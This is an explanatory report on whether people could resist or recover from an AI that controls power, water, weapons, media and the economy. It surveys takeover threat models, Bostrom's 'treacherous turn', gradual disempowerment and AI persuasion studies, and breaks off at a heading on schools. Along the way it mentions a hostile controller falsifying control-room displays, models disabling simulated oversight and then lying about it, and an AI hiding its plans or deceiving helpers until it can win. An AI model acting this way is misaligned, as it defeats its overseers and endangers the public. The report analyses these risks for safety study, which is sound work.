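# Human defences against an AI that controls critical infrastructure

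## What it means for an AI to run critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would quickly endanger life or public order, such as power, water, transport, communications and payments. Each has a controller, which reads the sensors and decides what the valves, switches, vehicles or accounts do next. The controller may be a person, a program or an AI. This report is about a possible future in which an advanced AI controls much of a society, including its weapons, schools, media and economy, by methods that people cannot follow. Researchers disagree about whether people could then stop the AI from acting against their wishes, and whether they could recover their services and institutions afterwards.

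The US government lists sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including dams and financial services, but not schools or media. Schools and media matter here too, because a population that has to take back its power stations from an AI needs trained people and a way to tell them what is happening.

### The control loop

Automated infrastructure runs on control loops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides the loop into three parts. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller. The controller compares it with a target, the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The loop then repeats.

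Suppose a pump fills a town's water tower, and the set point, or target level, is four metres. When the level sensor reads 3.6 metres, the controller starts the pump, and when the water reaches four metres, the controller stops it. This is a closed loop, because the resulting water level feeds back into the controller's next decision. In an open loop, the pump would follow fixed settings, such as running for two hours every night, whatever the level. In manual mode, a person watches the gauge and switches the pump on and off.

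One loop can also supply the set point for another. A program that forecasts demand might raise the tower's target from four metres to five, and the pump's controller would then fill the tower to the new level. An AI could therefore run a waterworks by choosing the targets for simpler controllers, without commanding any valves itself. NIST gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and people cannot reliably keep up with the fastest loops.

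The loops of different systems also affect one another. In one of NIST's examples, a microwave link fails and grid operators can no longer monitor part of their network. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance spreads into a blackout that may disrupt water treatment plants and fuel pipelines.

### Four degrees of AI authority

How far an AI runs such a system depends on what it may do without a person. For the water pump there are four main possibilities:

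- It advises. The AI recommends pumping at 2 a.m., when electricity is cheap, and an operator decides and throws the switch.
- It acts after approval. The AI prepares the command, and nothing moves until the operator confirms it.
- It acts unless vetoed. The AI announces the command and carries it out ten minutes later if the operator has not cancelled it.
- It acts alone. The AI runs the pump, and the operator can read a log afterwards.

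These four simplify longer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote work under the sea. In the later version that *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses, the computer gives no help at level one and decides everything at level ten. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can monitor the agent but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

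An operator who confirms every command without checking it, perhaps because the AI has been right for a year, formally holds a power of approval but no longer exercises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems that designers still have to solve. Even a diligent operator cannot approve or veto commands in a loop that completes in milliseconds, so approval and veto can only cover slower decisions, such as set points and schedules.

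### How far AI runs each sector in late 2026

In power and water, AI mostly predicts and advises. The best official description of this is in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the document with partners in five other countries and released it in December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

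CISA and ASD's ACSC describe how AI is used at each layer of this equipment. Near the bottom, some local controllers run small predictive models that balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. Higher up, models check for early signs of equipment failure and alert the operators. Owners typically use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in their business offices, on data that has already left the plant. The agencies advise owners to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, and they judge that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

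In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University describes a more advanced stage. Bailey says utilities already use models that decide how to route power across thousands of substations, and that such a model might one day calculate that cutting off a region was the best choice. But Bailey names no utility, and the agencies' examples mix established uses with potential ones, so it is unclear from either source how many grids already work this way.

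Outside the utilities, the uses of AI vary more. Bailey reports that transport networks rely on AI to route traffic. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that include autonomous weapons, social media recommender systems, and Dutch software that wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists tutoring and writing among the everyday uses of chatbots. The table lists these uses and the people who can overrule the AI in each. Its last column is an estimate based on the kind of work involved.

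| Sector | What AI decides | Who can overrule it | If it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Autonomous weapons can attack without a further order; AI also advises on whether to use force | Commanders and operators, to a degree that depends on the weapon | Crews would aim and fire themselves, and react more slowly |
| Transport | Which routes some traffic takes | Traffic controllers and dispatchers | Staff would plan routes, with more delay |
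| Schools | Little directly; chatbots tutor and help with writing | Teachers | Lessons would go on, though pupils used to the help might struggle |
| Media | Which posts and videos people see online | The companies that run the platforms | Feeds would need a simpler order, such as newest first |
| Economy | Parts of office work, and some checks on benefit claims | Employers, public agencies and courts | Work would slow, most of all where firms had cut staff |

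AI acts alone most clearly in media, where no editor approves each item in a feed. In schools and most offices, it advises. Its role in weapons is less clear. US policy requires designs that leave commanders and operators an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force, but that word does not specify which of the four degrees applies.

The economic evidence is also becoming dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, so the share in late 2026 is probably higher. Because the sectors share software, AI can disrupt a service without formally running it. Chin and colleagues cite AI agents that accidentally shut down systems and affected communications around the world while working on the code of Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider.

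### Losing control, resisting and recovering

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises failures of oversight, in which people do not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic.

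Chin and colleagues think that definitions of this kind leave out what control is. Their definition starts with people, who are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes four things. In a town that wants clean water, for example, the council must be able to choose its goals and change them later. The waterworks must have a working control loop. It must also have enough capacity for whatever happens (called requisite variety), such as pumps that can cope with a heatwave. And the goals of the contractors and subsystems must fit the town's own.

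Any of the four can fail partly or briefly. A truck driver who skids on a wet road loses control but may regain it and still arrive safely. Small losses can also add up to a large one. Chin and colleagues note that the Titanic could have floated with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Any claim that control has been lost needs to specify who lost it and over which goal. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

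The two accounts classify the same events differently. If an AI lets the water tower run dry and the staff switch to manual mode within the hour, Chin and colleagues would say the town briefly lost control of a low-level goal, but the report's definition does not apply. If the AI instead keeps the tower full for years but nobody can replace it or change its targets, the report's definition does apply. On Chin and colleagues' broader account, the residents in this second case still get their water but have lost the power to choose anything else.

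The broader account of loss of control is more useful for prevention because it helps people catch losses while they are small. But it covers too much to distinguish emergencies from lesser losses. From here on, "loss of control" has the narrower meaning.

Resisting means stopping the AI from doing what people do not want while it still runs the infrastructure. Recovering means restoring essential services and human decision-making after the AI has been stopped or has failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which halts the incident; threat neutralisation, which removes the danger before anyone relaxes the containment; and recovery. Resisting covers the first two steps. Success at resisting or recovering does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a town that shuts down its AI within a minute might still go without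 water for a month.

### Seizure, delegation and two kinds of bad controller

An AI could come to run critical infrastructure through seizure, by taking access or authority that people did not give it, or through delegation, when people hand the authority over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control themselves.

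Delegating control to an AI can make it easier for the AI to seize more control later. The report lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. Employers and governments expand all three when they delegate, often under pressure to save money or to adopt the technology before their rivals do. An AI that later tried to seize control would not need to obtain the permissions they had already granted. For example, an AI that already sets the target for every pump in a region does not need to break into the waterworks.

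The difference between a faulty controller and a hostile one also matters. A faulty controller might let the tower run dry by mistake, because a sensor has drifted or the weather is unlike anything in its training data. A hostile controller works against its operators, and might empty the tower while the control room display shows it as full. "Hostile" here describes the controller's conduct and implies nothing about feelings.

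It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI is faulty or hostile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent was competent but had learned the wrong goal, and it counts as faulty because it did nothing to work against the researchers. A more capable system with a wrong goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal, which would make it hostile. In laboratory tests, some models have already disabled simulated oversight and afterwards made false statements about it.

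Gruetzemacher draws a similar distinction, between accidental and adversarial losses of control, and proposes a different response to each. Accidental losses stop once someone breaks the connections that sustain them, so automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts of a stock exchange, suit them. An adversarial AI adapts to each countermeasure, so people would have to escalate step by step. These categories match "faulty" and "hostile" only loosely, because Gruetzemacher also counts long overdependence on AI as accidental, even where no machine malfunctions.

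A second pump protects a town against breakdowns because two sound pumps seldom fail on the same day, but a hostile AI that controls both can stop them at the same time. NIST likewise warns that redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function, may not be enough against human attackers.

### Three views and six questions

One view is that people would be defeated, because a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task) could foresee and overcome whatever they tried. Another is that people would give up control step by step, because each handover would seem sensible at the time. This process is called gradual disempowerment. A third view is that people could hold out, because physical limits, independent equipment and trained staff would always leave them some way to act.

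The three views part on six questions:

1. Can people defend themselves against something they do not understand?
2. Would human overseers notice in time?
3. Can engineers build systems that fail safely under a controller they do not trust?
4. Would backups and manual operation work?
5. Could anyone switch the AI off?
6. Could society recover afterwards?

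## The view that people would be defeated

Some researchers think that if an advanced AI turned against humanity, it would win. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on the blog Cold Takes, means this literally in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*: AI systems could kill everyone, enslave them or forcibly contain them, even against the combined forces of the whole world. For an AI that already runs critical infrastructure, the argument has four premises:

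1. The AI plans better than the people who might oppose it.
2. It already holds the systems they would fight with, such as weapons, communications and power.
3. It moves against people only when it expects to win.
4. People therefore get no useful warning.

If all four hold, people lose. Karnofsky considers only whether an attack could succeed, and leaves the question of why the AI would act against people for later.

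### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In Karnofsky's summary, Bostrom imagines an AI that improves its own design, breaks into computers, manipulates people, makes money and develops new weapons. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it fails.

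That last step is true by definition, so the dispute is about whether any AI could get so far ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expressed doubts in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He pointed out that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would do a trillion dollars' worth of work but still be smaller than the world's militaries. Governments would also be more likely to confiscate its assets than to let it steal theirs. Christiano concluded that an AI would need a fast jump in ability that surprised most of the world.

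Another participant objected that an AI would not need to outgrow the whole economy if it could capture a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. This objection is stronger when the AI already controls power grids and weapons, because Christiano's calculation assumes that the AI starts as a small outsider and has to grow.

The group also argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Critics replied that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too, and might come to power by advising one side in a war between people.

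Karnofsky thinks that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. The calculation assumes that training the first human-level AI, around 2036, takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

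These inputs are rough, and counting the copies may overstate what they could do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that copies still need hardware, energy, local information and permissions, and may coordinate badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, defend the bluntest form of this view. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their book that people who build a superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. The book includes a story in which an AI overpowers humanity. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the story is only an illustration and that the smartest entity around would have many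 ways to win. A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed. The view is also hard to test, because whenever critics show that a particular plan for defeating people is unworkable, defenders can reply that people cannot foresee a smarter agent's moves.

### The AI that waits

Bostrom calls the moment of attack the "treacherous turn". While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and does so better as it becomes more capable. When it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation. In Bostrom's story, the public has concluded from years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in an isolated environment, find nothing wrong and release it.

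People would see good behaviour both from a sound AI and from one that was waiting to attack. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a grid's controller is waiting to attack. If a waiting controller never makes a visible mistake, a thousand faultless days leave the chance at 10%. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making one each day, and a sound controller never does, the same record lowers the chance to about 4%. A long record of good service is reassuring only if a waiting AI would probably have made a visible mistake by then.

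But waiting can reduce the AI's chance of winning. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that its operators will replace it before then. Its chance if it waits is only 18% (0.2 × 0.9), so it does better to attack now, even though people would probably defeat it. Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that an AI may be indifferent to being replaced if it expects its successor to have similar goals, and that it might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers trust the next system more. The premise that the AI waits is therefore weaker where operators often replace their systems and the replacements have different goals.

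Karnofsky expects scattered incidents before an attack, as there are before a revolution, but he thinks people would go on using AI because it was profitable. Some incidents have already happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their cyber capabilities. Those models acted before they could defeat anyone, which gave people a warning. How useful that warning is depends on what companies and governments change before they deploy more capable systems.

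### What control of infrastructure supplies

An AI that runs critical infrastructure already controls many of the systems that people would use to fight it. Karnofsky expects companies seeking profit to give AIs a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps control of cars, robots, drones and military aircraft. An AI without this control would first need a base with servers and factories that people could not shut down. Karnofsky suggests it might recruit people to rent property for it, or deceive the company whose servers it used. An AI that already operates power stations and drones could skip much of this.

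A hostile AI that controls infrastructure can also more easily keep people from noticing a problem, because it can falsify the control room's displays. False displays alone, however, would not deceive someone who climbed the water tower to check the level.

Controlling infrastructure does not make an AI a good planner. Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that help an AI act on the world by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Persistence is the ability to keep a process going over time, and strategic competence is the ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them. An AI that controls infrastructure has access and often persistence, and the infrastructure's owners may give it autonomy. A program that balances a regional grid could have all three without being able to predict what an army would do. It could cause a disastrous blackout, but it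 could not judge when an attack would succeed and so could not wait for the right moment.

### RAND's conditions for extinction

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, investigated whether AI could cause human extinction. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. Their starting hypothesis, Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

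The team judged that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team still considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also could not rule out the threat from mass production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

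Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would need four things: an objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would fail if it lacked any one of them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) later described an existentially threatening AI in similar terms, as one that might be deeply integrated with key systems, be able to survive without human maintainers, and have goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale.

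Karnofsky replies that people will themselves do most of the work of integrating AI. Even if they held back, a single AI could still break into enough servers to copy itself, and would find plenty of unused computing power to expand into. In late 2026, AI is still far from integrated into power and water systems. It mostly predicts and advises there, so owners can still decide how much control to hand over.

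The AI's need for human maintainers is a more serious obstacle. People repair the power grid's lines and replace its transformers, and an AI that killed them too early would lose its electricity. Karnofsky answers that AIs could recruit helpers through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment, and meanwhile build robots and factories. A patient AI would also keep its maintainers until it could manage without them.

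This reply is a stronger argument for defeat than for extinction. A conquered population can go on repairing power lines, so an AI could rule people for decades without meeting RAND's condition. Vermeer's findings therefore suggest that rapid extinction would be difficult, but they do not weaken most of Karnofsky's claim. However, people could withhold their labour from an AI that needed it, and physical limits on how fast the AI could build robots would prolong its dependence on them.

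### Why the AI might harm people

Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Soares disagrees that an AI would need to aim to kill people. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

Vermeer and Soares disagree partly about whether anything could reach every survivor without being meant to. Vermeer thinks follow-up actions would be necessary because people are so numerous and dispersed. But the greenhouse gas scenario gives Soares some support. If an AI released such gases for its own industrial reasons, they would affect people everywhere, although the AI would still have to evade international monitoring.

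Bostrom gives an example of how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to harm. An AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it cannot yet overcome resistance, it hides the idea until it can.

People might hope to prevent this by building an AI that they can fully control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that this is impossible for a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Restrictions such as isolated environments and shut-off mechanisms are at best temporary, and control over the AI's goals comes at a price. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

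- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The more a self-driving car relies on its own judgement, the less its passenger decides. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety. If people lose control, the superintelligence decides everything, but humanity may still survive.

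Yampolskiy's case is weaker than a general proof. One proof that the paper reproduces is that someone could take a safe AI, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered copy so that it could not be recalled. This shows that nobody can guarantee the safety of every AI in the world, but a town might still keep control of the one that runs its waterworks. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that humanity would probably solve the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. On this view, the danger comes from having too little time and too few chances to correct mistakes.

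### What would have to fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki describe six barriers between an advanced AI and a permanent catastrophe. In one possible sequence, all six fail:

- Alignment: the AI does not respect its designers' objectives or constraints.
- Evaluation: tests miss the danger, or decision-makers ignore the results.
- Containment: the AI has a channel through which it can do large-scale harm.
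- Governance: companies and regulators allow the deployment anyway.
- Intervention: people do not stop the harm in time.
- Preservation or recovery: survivors cannot keep or rebuild what they need.

The barriers don't have to fail in this order, and some routes to disaster bypass one or more of them. Containment can also fail without the AI escaping, because operators may give it broad access for convenience.

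Six barriers give strong protection only if they fail independently. If each failed independently one time in ten, all six would fail together one time in a million. If a single shared flaw disabled all of them one time in a hundred, the risk of all six failing together would be at least ten thousand times higher. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that barriers may share infrastructure, institutions, information or AI models. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs people turned to for help might be cooperating with the attackers, in which case every barrier that relied on those AIs could fail at once.

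Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a catastrophe from a permanent one, which they define as extinction, irreversible collapse or the permanent loss of human influence. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of then avoiding all three outcomes, the risk of a permanent outcome by this route is *p*(1 − *Q*). With *p* at 10% and *Q* at 95%, for example, it is 0.5%. The total risk also includes the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without any catastrophe, such as through gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these quantities or predict that AI will eliminate humanity.

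### What insiders believe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, agreed, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements. According to TechSpot, Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that the concern was AI improving itself into superintelligence.

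These statements are good evidence of what some well-placed people believe, and others share their concern. Fortune compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. That accusation is less plausible for Coxon, who had just resigned, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Axios itself describes the warnings as impossible to validate.

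A single figure for the risk of extinction also doesn't show how someone expects a conflict to go. A 10% risk could combine a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 25% chance that it turns on people and an 80% chance that it then kills everyone. It could also combine chances of 80%, 50% and 25% for the same three events, in which case humanity would usually survive the attack.

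## The view that people would give up control step by step

People could lose control of critical infrastructure without any AI attacking them. Companies, governments and households might hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the end point as a world in which people cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The AI would not have to win a war, plan in secret or be a superintelligence.

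### Drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought an early version of the argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

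Kaczynski expected people to lose control gradually, rather than surrender it deliberately or have it seized from them. They would let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions would be better. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would become too complex for people to make. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about a future in which people merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed untroubled, but the loss of control Kaczynski described would also happen through people getting used to each change.

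In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher examines a milder form of this drift that already exists. He defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He argues that public decisions that coerce people are legitimate only if those people can take part in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, and so threatens the legitimacy of government even when the decisions improve.

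Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has room, so a book might sit beside a kettle. The workers know why the system exists, but they cannot find anything without it. This does little harm in a warehouse, but if a tax office worked the same way, the people it chose to audit could not challenge the reasons they were chosen.

Danaher doubts that people should simply dismantle such systems. Algorithms can help electricity grids use more renewable energy and understaffed tax offices find evaders. They might also be less biased than officials, although they can copy officials' biases. In a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people. The gradual loss of control is hard to oppose because many of the people who lose influence also get better services.

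### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who had questioned Bostrom's account of a sudden takeover, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how services could seem to improve while they got worse. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can easily count reported crimes, but it is much harder to know how many crimes it has prevented. An AI that aims to lower the number of reports might find that discouraging people from reporting crimes works as well as catching burglars.

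For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complex, choosing those measures would itself require AI, which would also pursue something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but society might never fully agree that it was. Experts would be unsure too, because people really would be getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

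The essay also describes a faster ending. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and wait for an opportunity, like the AI in Bostrom's story. A war or a serious cyberattack could then make many systems fail together, at a time when people could not manage without them. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happened.

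A commenter under the essay objected that readers would wrongly imagine a future without robot armies, when any army that mattered by that stage would be robotic. People would avoid a battle only because they had already handed over the means to fight one. The main difference between the step-by-step view and the view that people would be defeated is therefore how the AI gains its power.

### How one handover leads to the next

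Kulveit and colleagues also explain why institutions would stop serving people. People influence governments and companies deliberately by voting and shopping, but they also have influence because these institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases also count for less.

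The process has four parts. Handing control to an AI benefits whoever does it, competitors have to follow, the institution stops needing people's labour and consent, and the handover becomes harder to reverse. As an example, an imaginary power company employs 200 planners and dispatchers at $100,000 a year each.

1. The company buys an AI that recommends repair schedules. It costs $2 million a year and saves $5 million. The staff still make every decision, and could drop the AI tomorrow.
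2. A rival bids for the contract to run the same grid. Its AI sends out crews and reroutes power unless somebody vetoes the command. To match the rival's price, the company does the same and cuts 100 jobs, which saves $10 million a year. To go back, it would have to hire and train 100 people.
3. The company keeps only ten of the remaining staff, and saves another $9 million a year. A strike would no longer interrupt the power supply, so managers can ignore the union. The regulator has few engineers left, and uses an AI to check the company's reports.
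4. The AI now coordinates a million batteries and car chargers every second, which no team of people could do by hand. Returning to human control would mean rebuilding the grid, at a cost of perhaps $400 million over three years.

By the end, the company saves $22 million a year, and going back would cost about 18 years of those savings. At each stage, the board compares the next step only with the one before it, so it never compares the last step with the first. The AI does not malfunction or deceive anyone.

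The example also shows where people could interrupt the process. If the regulator required every company to keep a staffed control room, none would lose a contract by doing so. Competition is also weaker in some sectors. A town's waterworks usually has no rival, so its owners can refuse an AI without losing customers, though they may still want one to save money. Competition is stronger between armies, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to delegate more to AI for fear of falling behind other countries.

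Three other pressures also favour replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI in moments but needs years to train a human expert. Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social security that do not apply to AI. When people expect a machine to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, so the employer soon needs the machine.

Reversal also becomes harder because the AI systems that people delegate to may influence the decision. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be one of those employees, and would not want people to undo the change. Gruetzemacher likewise warns that people may be unable to decide collectively to switch the AI off. Automatic circuit breakers might not switch it off either, because they need a clear signal to trip, and a gradual process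 may never produce one.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers and shippers supply it because people can pay. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay less in wages and would have less reason to produce what people need.

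People could lose control to different degrees. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to live. Rising pay would not rule this out. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

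The stable labour share is also evidence against this view, because tractors and computers replaced a great deal of human work during that century without reducing it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks, so people could move to other work, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on this difference, and a lasting fall in the labour share would be evidence that the difference is real.

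A government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare it with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison suggests a risk rather than an inevitable result, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

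### Media

Until recently, only people could spread ideas. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this limited the harm ideas could do, because a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea died out with it. AI systems can now write, select and spread material, and may do so faster than people can learn to recognise what is harmful.

Persuasion by AI is easier to test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who had the persuasive chat ended up about 9 points closer to the AI's position than people who had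 not. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 16 points, or 26 among those who had disagreed at the start.

Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, but about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

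Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI could therefore mobilise a sympathetic minority without convincing anyone else, and people organising against an AI could do the same.

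AI also did better than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. The debaters included four world champions and chose the topics, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage came from writing longer messages faster. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

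When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

All of these experiments paid people to take part, whereas campaigns usually struggle to get anyone's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found AI and ordinary campaign material about equally persuasive when people had to look at them. Each raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 points at first and about 5 points after a month. The researchers assumed that the campaign material's effect in real life would be only 1% of its effect in the survey.

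An AI that already ran news feeds, search engines and chatbots could reach people far more easily, and could repeat its message before the effect wore off. Nobody has tested persuasion under those conditions. Studies in which people talk to one chatbot for a few minutes cannot show what years of daily contact would do, or what would happen if rival AIs argued the other side.

### Schools

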